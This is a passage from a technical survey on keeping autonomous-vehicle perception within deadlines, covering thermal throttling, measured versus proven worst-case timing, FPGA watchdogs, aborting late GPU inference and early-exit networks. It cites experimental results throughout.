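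Whether a car's computer overheats depends on the workload and the cooling. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) cites a test of a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. An artificial stress test heated the GPU to 95.6 °C and triggered throttling, but a YOLOv8 detector drew about half the power and did not cause throttling. Mishra and colleagues' sign reader also stayed within safe temperatures on a 55-minute drive.

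Throttling delays every frame while the chip stays hot, whereas most other causes delay only occasional frames. *ThermE* (2026) ran a language model on an Orin for 150 minutes and found that the built-in protection activated only after the chip had used up most of its thermal margin, and response times then got worse.

### The operating system and the driver

Sinha and colleagues recorded a 98 ms run of a network whose median run time was 0.83 ms, even though the program that launched the network had a CPU core to itself. Each launch still went through NVIDIA's driver, which gives no timing guarantees, and disk and memory activity on the other cores could delay the launch in the driver.

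They then moved the whole loop onto the GPU, so the CPU took no part once it was running. Under the same background load, the gap between the slowest and fastest runs shrank to between 9 and 86 microseconds across five networks. Both versions ran the same networks on the same GPU, so the long delays must have come from the host (the CPU and its operating system). The method requires fixed clock speeds and a fixed memory layout, and it doesn't stop programs from competing for the GPU's caches and memory.

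Changing how Linux schedules the CPU may not make inference times more consistent. Liu, Wang and Shi compared the default scheduler with one that ranks programs by deadline, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For YOLOv3 running alone, the coefficient was 0.02 with the default scheduler, 0.13 with a deadline based on the slowest observed run, and 0.27 with a deadline based on the average run. One explanation they give is that the deadline scheduler lets a program continue after its deadline. They also conclude that deadlines based on the average give less variation than deadlines based on the slowest run, but their coefficients were higher with average-based deadlines for both networks they tested.

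### A proven bound and a measured maximum

Establishing a worst-case execution time (WCET) requires a proof that the bound holds for every possible input and hardware state. Engineers sometimes use a measured maximum as if it were a WCET, but it is only the slowest run observed during a test.

On a simple processor, an analyst can find the worst-case execution time (WCET) by adding up clock cycles along the longest path through the program. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that this works badly on modern chips because caches, pipelines and layers of memory make execution times vary widely, which makes a tight bound hard to find. A cautious bound assumes conditions that almost never occur, and a system designed around it leaves its processors idle most of the time. Industry often relies on testing plus a rule of thumb, such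 as a 50% margin on processor use.

Different hardware could make the analysis easier. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) describes a custom processor for neural networks whose compiler schedules every access to external memory in advance. It notes that earlier predictable processors were much slower than GPUs. Schedulers for ordinary GPUs tend to use measurements instead. *DARIS* (2025), for example, is meant for soft deadlines and plans using each network's longest recent run time.

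As a test goes on, the measured maximum can rise but never fall. Suppose that one frame in 50,000 suffers a long delay and that the delays are independent. The chance of seeing at least one in a trace of n frames is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

which is 4% for 2,000 frames and 86% for 100,000. Most short tests would miss the delay entirely. Even 100,000 frames without a late one would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 3 in 100,000. At ten frames a second, that is one late frame about every 56 minutes.

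Statistical models are also unreliable when fitted to small samples. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) fitted a curve to measured inference times and used it to choose a clock speed at which 5% of runs would miss their deadline. With few measurements, the curve underestimated how long the slowest runs would take, so the method chose too low a speed and well over 5% of runs missed their deadline. More measurements corrected this, but only for conditions like those in the test. For example, a ten-minute trace on the Raspberry Pi would have contained no throttled runs.

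### An FPGA with an enforced deadline

In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) set out to prove what they could about a perception system's timing, measure the rest and enforce a deadline on the output. They used FlashOcc, a network that turns images from six cameras into a 3D map of the free and occupied space around a car. They ran it on the AMD Kria KR260, a board with an FPGA that draws at most 6.6 watts during inference. Most of the network runs on AMD's DPU, a neural-network accelerator that they load onto the FPGA. The DPU can't perform two of the network's operations, so they designed circuits for those.

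The first experiment compared processors by running ResNet-50, an image classifier, up to 100,000 times on one fixed input, so any variation in timing had to come from the platform.

| Processor | Slowest run divided by median |
|---|---|
| KR260, one inference per frame | 1.44 |
| KR260, six inferences per frame | 2.0 |
| RTX 4090, a desktop GPU | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 1.1 to 4.4, depending on power mode and run |
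| NVIDIA L4, a data-centre GPU, worst run | 23.6 |

The Orin's maximum latency kept rising as the trace got longer. The comparison favours the FPGA because the researchers had exclusive use of it, while the L4 was in a shared cluster. Que and colleagues acknowledge that a GPU configured for real-time work would be a fairer comparison.

They also compared three mapping networks on a shared A100, another data-centre GPU. One might expect a sparse network's run time to vary more than a dense one's, because a sparse network skips empty space while a dense one processes everything.

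| Network | Type | Work per frame | Coefficient of variation | Slowest run divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | Sparse | Fixed | 1.1% | 1.11 |
| FlashOcc | Dense | Fixed | 12.6% | 1.72 |
| SparseOcc | Sparse | Depends on the input | 27.5% | 2.75 |

The two sparse networks are at opposite ends of the table, and the paper concludes that input-dependent work, not sparsity, causes the slow tail. Three networks on one GPU are limited evidence for that. FlashOcc does a fixed amount of work, but its latency varied over ten times as much as that of OPUS, perhaps because other users shared the machine. SparseOcc's latency also had almost no correlation with the number of objects (0.01) or occupied cells (−0.02), so the cause of its slow frames is still unclear.

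Linux can give a program real-time priority, which lets it run ahead of ordinary programs. With other programs loading the KR260's CPU, the slowest inference took 1.78 times the median. Surprisingly, giving real-time priority to the program that submits work to the DPU raised the ratio to 3.56 or 4.09, depending on whether the priority applied to single threads or the whole program. Reserving CPU cores for the program brought the ratio down to 1.08. The paper doesn't explain why priority raised the ratio. The program polls the DPU, repeatedly checking whether it has finished, and Sinha and colleagues warn that this kind of waiting can starve lower-priority work of CPU time. The program may have been starving something it depended on.

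### Three layers of guarantee

Que and colleagues start from a formula for the worst-case time:

T_wcet = T_host + Σ C_s/f_s + T_dma

Here C_s is the number of clock cycles that stage s needs, f_s is its clock frequency, T_host is the time spent on the CPU, and T_dma is the time spent moving data. The middle term is a bound only if C_s is the same for every scene.

The two custom circuits meet this condition. One projects image features into the 3D map. Because the cameras are fixed to the car, calibration determines in advance which points go into which cell, and the circuit processes 302,558 points on every frame. That takes about 930,000 cycles, or 4.7 ms at 200 MHz. The other circuit enlarges an intermediate map. It takes 3.44 ms and runs twice per frame. The combined cycle count, which is the first layer of the guarantee, gives a proven total of 11.6 ms per frame.

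The second layer is a set of measured limits for everything else, including most of the projection step. That step takes a median of 52.5 ms because the circuit has to stream its data from memory. It took up to 88.7 ms when other programs saturated the memory, and the cycle count covers about 5% of that time.

The third layer is a watchdog that publishes the previous map again if the new one is late:

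- O_t = Ô_t if T_t ≤ D
- O_t = W(O_{t−1}) if T_t > D

For each frame t, the system publishes a map O_t. If the time T_t taken to process the frame is within the deadline D, O_t is the newly computed map Ô_t. Otherwise, the system uses W to shift the last published map, O_{t−1}, to account for the car's movement, and flags the result as stale. Since O_{t−1} may already be stale, several late frames in a row make the system reuse the same increasingly old map.

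FlashOcc is too slow on this board for a 100 ms deadline, so the watchdog test used a stand-in that runs ResNet-50 six times per frame and takes a median of 95.5 ms. Without the watchdog, three runs of 100,000 frames each missed the deadline on 0.027% to 0.152% of frames, and the slowest frame took 169 ms. With the watchdog, three more runs delivered an output for all 300,000 frames, and no output came more than 10.2 ms after the deadline.

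That delay arose because the watchdog is a program on the CPU and sometimes wakes up late. A timer in the FPGA's circuitry would avoid the problem, but the researchers haven't built one. So the 110.2 ms limit on delivery is also a measured maximum, and a longer test could exceed it. The watchdog also adds some load. In one run with it, the computation missed its deadline 2.75 times as often as in a comparable run without it.

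### What an old map leaves out

A pedestrian who comes into view during a late frame is missing from the republished map. If the next frame is on time, she appears 100 ms late, and a car travelling at 12 m/s has covered another 1.2 metres. After ten late frames in a row, it has covered 12 metres.

Que and colleagues measured how the map gets worse as it ages. Pedestrian recall is the share of map cells containing pedestrians that the network labels as pedestrian.

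| Age of the map | Pedestrian recall | Pedestrian cells marked as occupied by anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 14.8% | 42.5% |
| 0.5 seconds | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 second | 8.1% | 37.0% |

The dataset's labels are half a second apart, too far apart to test the 100 ms delay that a single miss causes, which presumably does less harm. The fresh map is the more serious problem because it labels fewer than one in six pedestrian cells correctly and marks more than half of them as free space. The paper states that this accuracy is far below what a braking function needs.

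The complete FlashOcc pipeline takes about 1.3 seconds per frame on the board, and the proven 11.6 ms is less than 1% of that. With a 100 ms deadline, every frame would be late. A watchdog that followed its rule literally would then keep publishing shifted copies of the first map indefinitely, and each copy would be on time and correctly marked as stale. A system that uses this rule therefore also needs a limit on how old the output may get before the car brakes.

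A low ratio of maximum to median latency doesn't make a system fast enough, either. On the shared A100, the same network had a median latency of 33.5 ms and a maximum of 57.5 ms over 2,000 frames. Its ratio of 1.72 is worse than the FPGA's in the ResNet-50 test, yet every frame met the 100 ms deadline. The trace is short and the A100 is a data-centre card, so this doesn't settle which hardware a car should use.

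### Whether late frames are random

To estimate what the watchdog costs on average, Que and colleagues combine the recall of fresh and stale maps:

R ≈ (1 − p) R_fresh + p R_stale

With a deadline miss rate of 0.088%, and recall of 14.8% for fresh maps and 11.6% for stale ones, average recall falls by 0.003 percentage points. This assumes that whether a frame is late is unrelated to what is in the scene.

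The 100,000-frame runs can't test that assumption because they replay a single input. FlashOcc does the same work on every frame, which supports the assumption, since a crowded scene can't slow the network itself. In a car, though, the board's CPU and memory would probably be shared with other software. Tracking, prediction and planning all do more work on busy roads, and memory traffic can delay the pipeline substantially, as it did in the projection step.

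Suppose late frames were 20 times as common at the moments when a pedestrian steps out. Then 1.8% of frames at those moments would be late instead of 0.088%, but such moments are so rare that the average recall would hardly change. The 11.6% figure is also too optimistic for this case, because the old map's recall is zero for someone who has just appeared, while the figure covers all pedestrians in the dataset, many of whom were probably already visible half a second earlier.

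A late frame can also make the frames after it late. In one of the watchdog runs, the slowest computation took 132.5 ms. If a camera delivered a frame every 100 ms and the system processed all of them in order, the next frame would have to wait 32.5 ms. At the median computation time of 95.5 ms, the system would catch up by only 4.5 ms per frame, so the next seven frames would also be late. The traces exclude this waiting because they time each frame from when its inference is submitted. Replaying recorded drives through the complete software at the camera's actual frame rate would show how often late frames occur consecutively, and whether they occur when people are in the road.

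## Stopping a computation that has missed its deadline

In the FPGA example, a 132.5 ms computation would make the next seven frames late, because the processor would still be computing a result that had already missed its deadline. Aborting the late computation frees the processor for the next frame.

Aborting a late computation frees the processor and discards the unfinished work, which suits a frame whose result is now worthless. Preemption also frees the processor, but it only pauses the computation while something more urgent runs, then resumes it where it stopped. This suits work that will still be useful later. If the system just ignores the late result, the processor still finishes computing it.

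### Why a GPU is hard to stop

An ordinary program can't remove a kernel from the GPU's queue, and the queue can be long. In *curtSCHED*, Zhang and Mueller counted 555 kernel launches per frame for the detector YOLOv4 on a Jetson AGX Orin. The CPU can usually submit kernels faster than the GPU runs them, so the rest of the network may already be in the queue when the deadline passes.

Killing the program removes its queued work, but also clears its GPU memory, including the network's weights and everything the program set up at the start. The restarted program has to load all of that again before it can process another frame. *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reports that removing only the model, the image classifier ResNet-50, took 4.32 ms on average and 5.8 ms at the 99th percentile on an Orin, not including any reloading.

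Some research systems stop a kernel partway through. Fan, Ren and colleagues call this approach reset-based in *GPREEMPT*. The wait-based alternative works with a broad range of programs but responds slowly. Zhang and Mueller describe a reset-based scheme that kills a kernel midway and launches it again later. It relies on neural-network kernels giving the same output when rerun on the same input. A late frame wouldn't need the second launch, so the method would suit aborts well. However, it requires patching the GPU driver's binary code, and the patch doesn't carry over to other driver versions or hardware generations.

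### Running the network in chunks

The usual workaround doesn't modify the driver. The program divides the network into chunks of consecutive layers and submits them one at a time, waiting for each to finish and then checking the clock. If the deadline has passed, it doesn't submit the next chunk.

In the worst case, the program checks the clock just before the deadline and submits the longest chunk. It can't stop until that chunk finishes and the CPU has noticed, so

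abort delay ≤ C_max + o

where C_max is the longest time any chunk can take and o is the overhead of launching a chunk and waiting for it. Some programs keep a second chunk in the queue so that the GPU never sits idle between chunks, which raises the limit to about 2C_max + o.

Smaller chunks shorten the abort delay but add overhead to every frame. Suppose a GPU detector normally takes 95.5 ms, frames arrive every 100 ms and each frame's deadline is 100 ms after it arrives. Suppose also that each chunk adds 0.03 ms, the time Chen and colleagues measured for the CPU to synchronise with the GPU after an abort. If the program aborts a slow frame at its deadline, the next frame starts late by the abort delay. That frame meets its own deadline only if the abort delay and its total chunk overhead add up to no more than 4.5 ms.

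| Equal chunks | Worst abort delay | Normal run time | Margin | Is the next frame on time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 ms | 95.5 ms | 4.5 ms | No |
| 10 | 9.6 ms | 95.8 ms | 4.2 ms | No |
| 30 | 3.2 ms | 96.4 ms | 3.6 ms | Yes |
| 100 | 1.0 ms | 98.5 ms | 1.5 ms | Yes |
| 200 | 0.5 ms | 101.5 ms | None | No, every frame is late |

With 30 chunks, the program loses one result to the slow frame instead of delaying eight, but chunking adds 0.9 ms of overhead to every frame. If one frame in 1,000 runs late and aborting it saves 30 ms, the average saving is only 0.03 ms per frame. Chunking therefore prevents delays to later frames but uses far more processor time than the aborts save.

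Checking after every kernel would be too slow. At 0.03 ms each, checks after all 555 of YOLOv4's kernels would add 17 ms per frame, about half the time between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* found that the overhead also rises when more programs share the CPU.

The table's figures also hold only if every chunk runs at its normal speed. If one chunk stalls for 40 ms and makes the frame late, the program can't abort during the stall. C_max therefore needs a bound on the slowest run of a chunk, which is as hard to prove as a bound for the whole network. A chunk also can't be shorter than a single kernel. *Hummingbird* (2026) reports kernels that last from several microseconds to tens of milliseconds. Their thread blocks, the groups of threads that the GPU schedules together, are consistently short, so a scheduler could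 in principle divide a long kernel into several smaller launches.

A divided network's running time also depends on where it is divided. *Pantheon* (Han, Zhou and Li, 2024) compared two ways of dividing the classifier VGG19. The network took 12.26 ms when each heavy layer shared a chunk with the light layers after it, and 13.88 ms when they were in separate chunks. Separating them prevents the software from merging the layers into one efficient operation.

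### What Jetson boards allow

NVIDIA's standard software lets a program assign priorities to its streams, which are queues of kernels. Chen and colleagues tested this on an AGX Orin by running three image classifiers at once: one small, one medium and one large. Each classifier's deadline was 20% longer than its average time when running alone. The table shows the share of frames that missed the deadline.

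| Setting | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 100% | 51.9% |
| Stream priorities | 100% | 100% | 51.2% |
| A third of the GPU each | 63.0% | 3.6% | 0% |

Priorities made almost no difference, because large kernels already filled the GPU. Dividing the GPU helped the larger networks but left the small one with too little computing power. The researchers divided it with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, although Zhang and Mueller say embedded boards such as the AGX don't support it. The two teams may have used different software versions.

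Real priority between programs requires changes below the application. Wang and colleagues modified the driver on Jetson Xavier and Orin boards so that an urgent program can take the GPU from a less urgent one, and applications only have to mark where their GPU work begins and ends. Weaver and Bakita (*Enabling Transparent Priority Scheduling for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025) added a priority scheduler that needs no changes to applications and cut the maximum latency of an urgent network by 32–41%. Both methods control which program uses the GPU next, but neither discards a late frame. With unmodified software on these boards, aborting still means waiting for submitted kernels to finish. Newer hardware such as the Jetson Thor may behave differently.

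### Pausing one network for another

*Pantheon* uses chunks for preemption. It keeps them in a CPU queue sorted by deadline and sends them to the GPU one at a time. When a more urgent job arrives, its chunks go to the front, and the interrupted network's intermediate results stay in memory until it resumes. Scheduling took an average of 46 microseconds with up to four jobs and 219 microseconds with more than four, up to 11.

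Unlike aborting a computation, pausing it requires saving its intermediate results. For the classifier GoogLeNet, cutting the network at evenly spaced points left an average of 54.1 MB to save, which took about 0.88 ms. Cutting it where its parallel branches rejoin reduced the saving time to 0.37 ms.

Han and colleagues tested three sets of networks on a Jetson Xavier NX, for traffic, a service robot and a drone ground station. *Pantheon* missed 0.39–1.10% of deadlines, compared with 2.4–31.8% for an earlier scheduler that couldn't pause a network. *Pantheon* can also let a resumed network finish early with a less accurate answer, and disabling that option raised the miss rate at least 14-fold. Pausing alone only reorders the work, so an overloaded GPU still finishes something late.

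On a toy-sized car driving round an indoor course, the miss rate averaged 3.59%. At 30 frames a second, that is about one late result per second for each network.

### What ERDOS does after a miss

Once a component has stopped, the components after it still need an input, and its own stored data may be half updated. ERDOS, the software behind D3, deals with both problems through a handler, a short piece of code that the developer writes for the case of a missed deadline. It works as follows:

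1. When the first message for a frame arrives, ERDOS adds the component's time allowance to the current time. The sum is the deadline.
2. It keeps all pending deadlines in a queue, earliest first, and removes one when the component delivers its output.
3. If a deadline passes first, ERDOS starts the handler, which quickly publishes a substitute. A planner's handler might take the last path and shift it to the car's current position.
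4. The original computation then stops or carries on, depending on which of two policies the developer chose.

Under the Abort policy, the computation ends and the handler has to repair the component's data. Suppose a tracker has updated the positions of seven of its twelve pedestrians when the deadline passes. If it stopped there, the next frame would start with positions from two different moments. ERDOS saves a version of the data for each frame and makes changes permanent only when the work on that frame is complete. The handler receives both the last complete version and the half-finished one, so it can discard the seven updates or update the other five with a quick estimate.

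Under Continue, the handler publishes a substitute result while the original computation keeps running. The late result can still replace the substitute, and the component saves the more accurate data for later frames. This prevents one rough result from degrading later ones, but the original computation continues to occupy the processor.

In tests by Gog and colleagues, the handler started about 0.1 ms after a miss, five times faster than a comparable mechanism in ROS, a widely used robot software framework. Over 50 km of simulated driving, handlers reduced the share of end-to-end deadlines that passed without an output from 0.6% to zero.

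That zero counts substitute outputs as on time, so it doesn't mean that the full computation always finished. The paper doesn't report which policy produced the result or how often a handler had to supply the output. Abort applies to a component's program code, so any kernels already queued on the GPU would presumably still run. The evidence that enforcing deadlines makes driving safer is weak, since enforcing the best fixed deadline prevented only two collisions in the same study.

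### Acting before the deadline

By the time a deadline passes, a car may have lost time it needed for braking. In *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time*, Toba and Azumi (2024) check the chance of meeting the deadline at the start of every step in the chain. In one example, the final step has a deadline at 100 ms and takes up to 15 ms in 72% of runs, up to 20 ms in another 18%, up to 25 ms in 8% and up to 30 ms in 2%.

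| Latest start | Chance of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|
| 70 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 98% |
| 80 ms | 90% |
| 85 ms | 72% |

If the designer requires a 95% chance of finishing on time, the step has to start by 75 ms. A start at 78 ms raises an alarm, although the step would still have a 90% chance. For earlier steps, the method combines the distributions of all the remaining steps in advance. On a graph of 100 steps, about the size of Autoware, this took less than 40 seconds. While driving, the car only has to compare each start time with a stored limit.

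In simulations, the 95% threshold gave an average warning of 198 ms, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres. Requiring certainty increased the average warning to 302 ms but caused many more false alarms. With a 90% threshold, the system failed to detect up to about 5% of missed deadlines.

The simulations deliberately overloaded the processors to cause missed deadlines, which makes false alarms look less serious than they would be on a system that rarely misses them. If one frame in 1,000 is really late and the method wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Toba and Azumi intend an alarm to trigger a safe manoeuvre, so a false alarm could cause needless braking. If the alarm only aborted an inference, one frame would be lost. The method's calculation treats the steps' running times as independent, but a crowded street or a hot chip can slow several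 of them at once.

### A backup processor

Chen and colleagues send each image to the GPU of an AGX Orin and to a separate FPGA board, which stores it. When the GPU reaches a chosen layer, the CPU uses the elapsed time, and for some networks readings such as temperature and load, to predict when the network will finish. If the predicted finish is after the deadline, the CPU aborts the GPU job and tells the FPGA to run a smaller network on the stored image. Setting the abort flag and triggering the FPGA takes the CPU 0.7 microseconds, and the signal arrives about 0.6 ms later. The GPU is free after another 0.03 ms, probably because the CPU has waited for it at the chosen layer and hasn't queued the remaining layers.

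A later decision is more reliable but leaves less time for the backup. These are the options for ResNet-50, which has a 16 ms deadline and an accuracy of 76.2% on the GPU:

| Decision at | Backup network | Run time on the FPGA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 ms | ResNet-50 with 8-bit numbers | 11.7 ms | 75.6% |
| 6.6 ms | MobileNetV2 | 4.5 ms | 71.9% |
| 11.6 ms | MobileNetV1 | 2.6 ms | 67.8% |
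| 13.8 ms | Compressed MobileNetV1 | 0.7 ms | 51.9% |

The deadlines were chosen so that the GPU alone would miss them in 10–20% of runs. The backup cut misses from 10% to 0.5% for ResNet-50, from 15% to 1.7% for the object detector Faster R-CNN, and from 20% to 1.0% for PointPillars, which detects objects in LiDAR data.

For ResNet-50, though, the first row of the table suggests a simpler design, in which the FPGA runs the 8-bit version on every image and finishes on time with 75.6% accuracy. The combined system reached 74.0–75.6%, counting late answers as wrong, so the GPU did not improve accuracy. Keeping the substitute as a backup makes more sense for the other two networks, where it loses 10–13% of the original's accuracy.

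When all three networks shared one FPGA, a request failed if the FPGA was already busy. The researchers selected a plan that missed 1.4–1.7% of deadlines. Another plan, in which decisions were always made as late as possible, missed only 0.4–1.0% and might be safer for a car, but they rejected it because its average accuracy score was half a percentage point lower.

### When every frame is late

The main objection to aborting is that it discards work already done, and can do so on every frame. Suppose a detector needs 110 ms per frame on a crowded street, the deadline is 100 ms and the camera delivers ten frames a second. A system that aborts at the deadline gets no detections while the street stays crowded. If it let each computation finish and then took the newest frame, it would get about nine results a second, each 110 to 210 ms old.

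Whether those results are worthless depends on where the deadline came from. For a car travelling at 7 m/s that detects a pedestrian 20 m away, the earlier stopping formula allows 1.83 seconds of latency for the whole chain, so a detection that is 110 ms old is still useful. Experiments often derive the deadline from the camera's frame interval instead, as Han and colleagues did, and missing such a deadline doesn't make a result useless. An abort is easier to justify when the deadline marks the last moment the car could act.

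The Continue policy avoids losing the work but doesn't fix the overload. At 110 ms per frame, the detector falls another 10 ms behind with each frame unless the system skips some. It is better to change how the system processes the next frame. D3 notifies its policy of each miss, and the policy can switch to a faster detector, so the car might lose one or two frames before results resume. A network that can give usable intermediate answers could avoid losing even those. The backup processor also supplies an answer for the current frame, but if a scene slowed several networks at once, they would compete for that processor.

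Zhang and Mueller argue that a car can tolerate occasional missing frames because neighbouring frames are so similar, provided that no more than a set number are missing in any window. Their system delays background work and doesn't abort late frames. It delivered a measured minimum of 27.1 results a second from a 30-frame-per-second input, from which they conclude that at most three frames in 30 go missing. That minimum doesn't fit their reported miss rate of at most 0.15%, which would leave 29.96 results a second.

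A limit of three misses in 30 frames also allows all three to be consecutive, which would stretch the gap between results from 33 to 133 ms. Consecutive misses are likely in a hard scene, because whatever slowed one frame is usually still there in the next. A system that aborts late work therefore needs a separate limit on consecutive aborts, after which it switches to a faster network or begins to brake.

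## Networks that can give an answer early

An ordinary network produces no answer until its last layer, so aborting a late frame wastes the work done on it. A network with earlier outputs can return a less accurate answer at the deadline instead of none.

The idea of giving an answer early is older than modern neural networks. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) studied planning problems in which the time available varies from one event to the next. They argued that planners need the best answer they can get in the time they have, whereas some existing algorithms offered a near-optimal answer in a reasonable time. They proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and return a result whose value depends on how long they ran.

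In real-time scheduling, Jane Liu and colleagues developed a related model, imprecise computation. It splits each task into a mandatory part, which must finish by the deadline, and optional parts, which improve the result if there is time. In a neural network, the mandatory part could be the layers up to the first usable output, and each later group of layers could be optional.

Some anytime algorithms are interruptible, so they can return their current answer at any time. Others are contract algorithms, which must be given their total run time before they start and may have nothing usable if stopped sooner. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues explain in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that running a contract algorithm repeatedly with growing budgets produces an interruptible one. This wastes time, because with budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 ms, the last run ends after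 150 ms, and an interruption just before then yields only the answer from the 40 ms run.

In *SubFlow*, Lee and Nirjon built a contract version of a neural network. They ranked its neurons by importance in advance and, for each image, activated only as many as fit the time budget. The classifier AlexNet could run up to 6.7 times faster, with an average accuracy loss of 3%. They also used the method on a small robot with a Jetson Nano, whose obstacle detector had to finish sooner when the robot drove faster. A contract network suits a deadline known when the frame arrives, but it can't adjust to a delay that begins while the network is processing the frame.

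### Adding exits to a network

An early exit is a small output network that branches off from an intermediate layer. *UniExit* (Guan, Ouyang and Zhang, 2026) ran classifiers with early exits on two Jetson boards. Each exit has a small convolution, a normalization step, an average over the whole image and a final layer that scores every class. The scores become probabilities, and the largest one is the exit's confidence in its answer.

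BranchyNet (2016) added such branches to standard image classifiers so that easy images could skip the remaining layers. Early layers, however, mostly pick out fine local detail, which is a poor basis for classifying a whole image. MSDNet (2018) therefore works at several image scales from the start and adds dense connections between its layers.

Developers usually train all the exits together by minimizing a weighted sum of their errors:

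Loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

Here L_k is the error of exit k on a training image, w_k is its weight, and exit K is the network's normal output. Early exits can harm later ones because all exits share the first layers. Training pushes those layers towards features that the first exit can use to classify the image, but later layers may need more general features.

Guan and colleagues reduce this conflict by giving deeper exits more weight (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the first three). They also penalize an exit for being less confident in the correct class than the exit before it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-50 with exits reached 76.2% accuracy with equal weights, 78.6% with the rising weights and 80.3% with the penalty as well. On the larger ImageNet collection, the two changes together raised accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.9%.

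### Leaving on confidence or on the clock

An early-exit network usually stops at the first exit whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Easy images finish early, so the average time falls, but the worst case gets longer because an image that never reaches the threshold passes through every layer and every exit. Guan and colleagues found that evaluating all the exits of ResNet-50 raised the computation to 134% of the original network's. An attacker can also design images that keep the confidence low.

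A clock rule compares the time left with the time that the next exit needs. The network continues past exit k only if

L_k + ΔL + ΔS ≤ B

where L_k is the time used so far, ΔL is the predicted time to reach and evaluate the next exit, ΔS is a safety margin and B is the time budget. Otherwise it answers at exit k, however unsure the answer is. The network can skip the exits it passes, which kept the computation for ResNet-50 at 101% of the original. But the program has to wait for the GPU at each possible exit before it can read the clock, as it does when it runs a network in chunks to allow aborts. The rule also depends on a good prediction of the next stage's time.

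Suppose a classifier has three exits and a 75 ms deadline, but the chip gets hot and runs 30% slower than expected.

| Exit | Normal time | Time after the slowdown | Accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 ms | 26 ms | 60% |
| Second | 40 ms | 52 ms | 72% |
| Last | 60 ms | 78 ms | 76% |

Suppose also that half of the images pass the confidence test at the first exit, where 95% of their answers are right. Another 30% pass at the second exit, with 75% right. The remaining 20% are hard images that go to the last exit, which gets 30% of them right. The second exit would have got only 10% of them right. Ignoring the time that the exits themselves take, the rules perform as follows:

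| Rule | Mean time at normal speed | Late frames after the slowdown | Right and on time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 34 ms | 20% | 70% |
| Clock, with stored stage times | 60 ms | 100% | 0% |
| Clock, with stored times and a 5 ms margin | 60 ms | None | 72% |
| Confidence, with the same clock rule as a limit | 34 ms | None | 72% |

Without a margin, the clock rule misses the deadline on every frame. At the second exit, 52 ms have passed and the stored time for the last stage is 20 ms, so the rule predicts a finish at 72 ms and the network continues. The last stage actually takes 26 ms, so the answer arrives late, at 78 ms. Adding a 5 ms margin raises the prediction to 77 ms, which is past the deadline, so the network stops at the second exit.

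After the slowdown, the confidence rule takes only 44 ms on average, far below the deadline, but every hard image is late. With the clock limit added, those images get answers on time, but only one in ten is correct. The combined rule does as well as the clock rule after the slowdown and uses much less computing time at normal speed.

Guan and colleagues tested a harsher version of this problem by changing the boards' clock speeds every 10 ms. Methods that relied on stored stage times met far fewer deadlines than they had at fixed speeds. UniExit, which predicts each stage's time from the current clock speeds and processor load, met 93–94% of deadlines for image classifiers. Widening its safety margin during rapid changes raised this to about 98%. At 30 frames a second, a 2% miss rate still means one late frame every 1.7 seconds on average.

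### Early answers on a busy GPU

Exits can also help when several requests compete for one GPU, because stopping one request early leaves more time for the others. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations*, divided a ResNet classifier into one mandatory stage and two optional ones. After each stage, their scheduler estimates how much another stage would raise the classifier's confidence, and it chooses the stages that add the most confidence in total without missing deadlines.

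The estimate assumes that each new stage halves the remaining distance to full confidence. An image at 0.9 would rise to 0.95 and an image at 0.4 would rise to 0.7, so the second image would benefit more from extra time. With this estimate, the scheduler's accuracy was usually within 2% of what it achieved when it knew every stage's confidence in advance.

*SEEB-GPU* (Subramaniyan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lets images exit based on confidence but adjusts the confidence threshold to the deadline. Its scheduler predicts how long a batch of images will take at each possible threshold and rules out the thresholds that would make the batch late. *EdgeServing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses exits by time alone. For each of three ResNet classifiers, its scheduler finds the deepest exit whose stored run time fits the deadline, then runs the classifier that will delay the others least.

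| Experiment | GPU | Baseline | Missed deadlines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | TITAN X (desktop) | Earliest deadline first, and two other schedulers | Almost none | 10–20% higher than the baselines |
| Subramaniyan and colleagues | RTX 3090 (desktop) | Three systems that always run the full network | 0%, against 46–60% with random arrivals | 83.5%, against 96.3% on a data-centre workload |
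| Cao and colleagues | RTX 3080 (desktop); also GTX 1650 and Jetson Orin Nano | Always running the full network | Under 1%, against 15.2% on the RTX 3080 | 76.8% under light load, 60.4% under heavy load |

The miss rates are low partly because Yao and colleagues record a miss only when the first stage doesn't finish in time. Their "worst-case" stage times are measurements from 10,000 runs of each stage, not proven bounds.

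For SEEB-GPU, the miss rates and accuracies in the table come from different workloads. On the data-centre workload, two of the three full-network systems also met every deadline, with 96.3% accuracy. SEEB-GPU lost 13 percentage points of accuracy for speed that the deadlines didn't require, because its cost formula rewards a shorter run time even when the deadline is already safe. More weight on confidence raised accuracy to as much as 94% and average latency only from 47 to about 50 ms. BranchyNet, which used a fixed threshold, also missed no deadlines on either workload but was only 76.6% accurate on the data-centre workload.

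The threshold also controls only the predicted time of a batch. If a batch contains many hard images, more images than predicted will go to the last exit, and the batch could still be late.

EdgeServing's accuracy at each exit shows how poor an on-time answer can be. These are the figures for CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time:

| Classifier | First exit | Second exit | Third exit | Last exit |
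|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6% | 12.1% | 30.8% | 74.4% |
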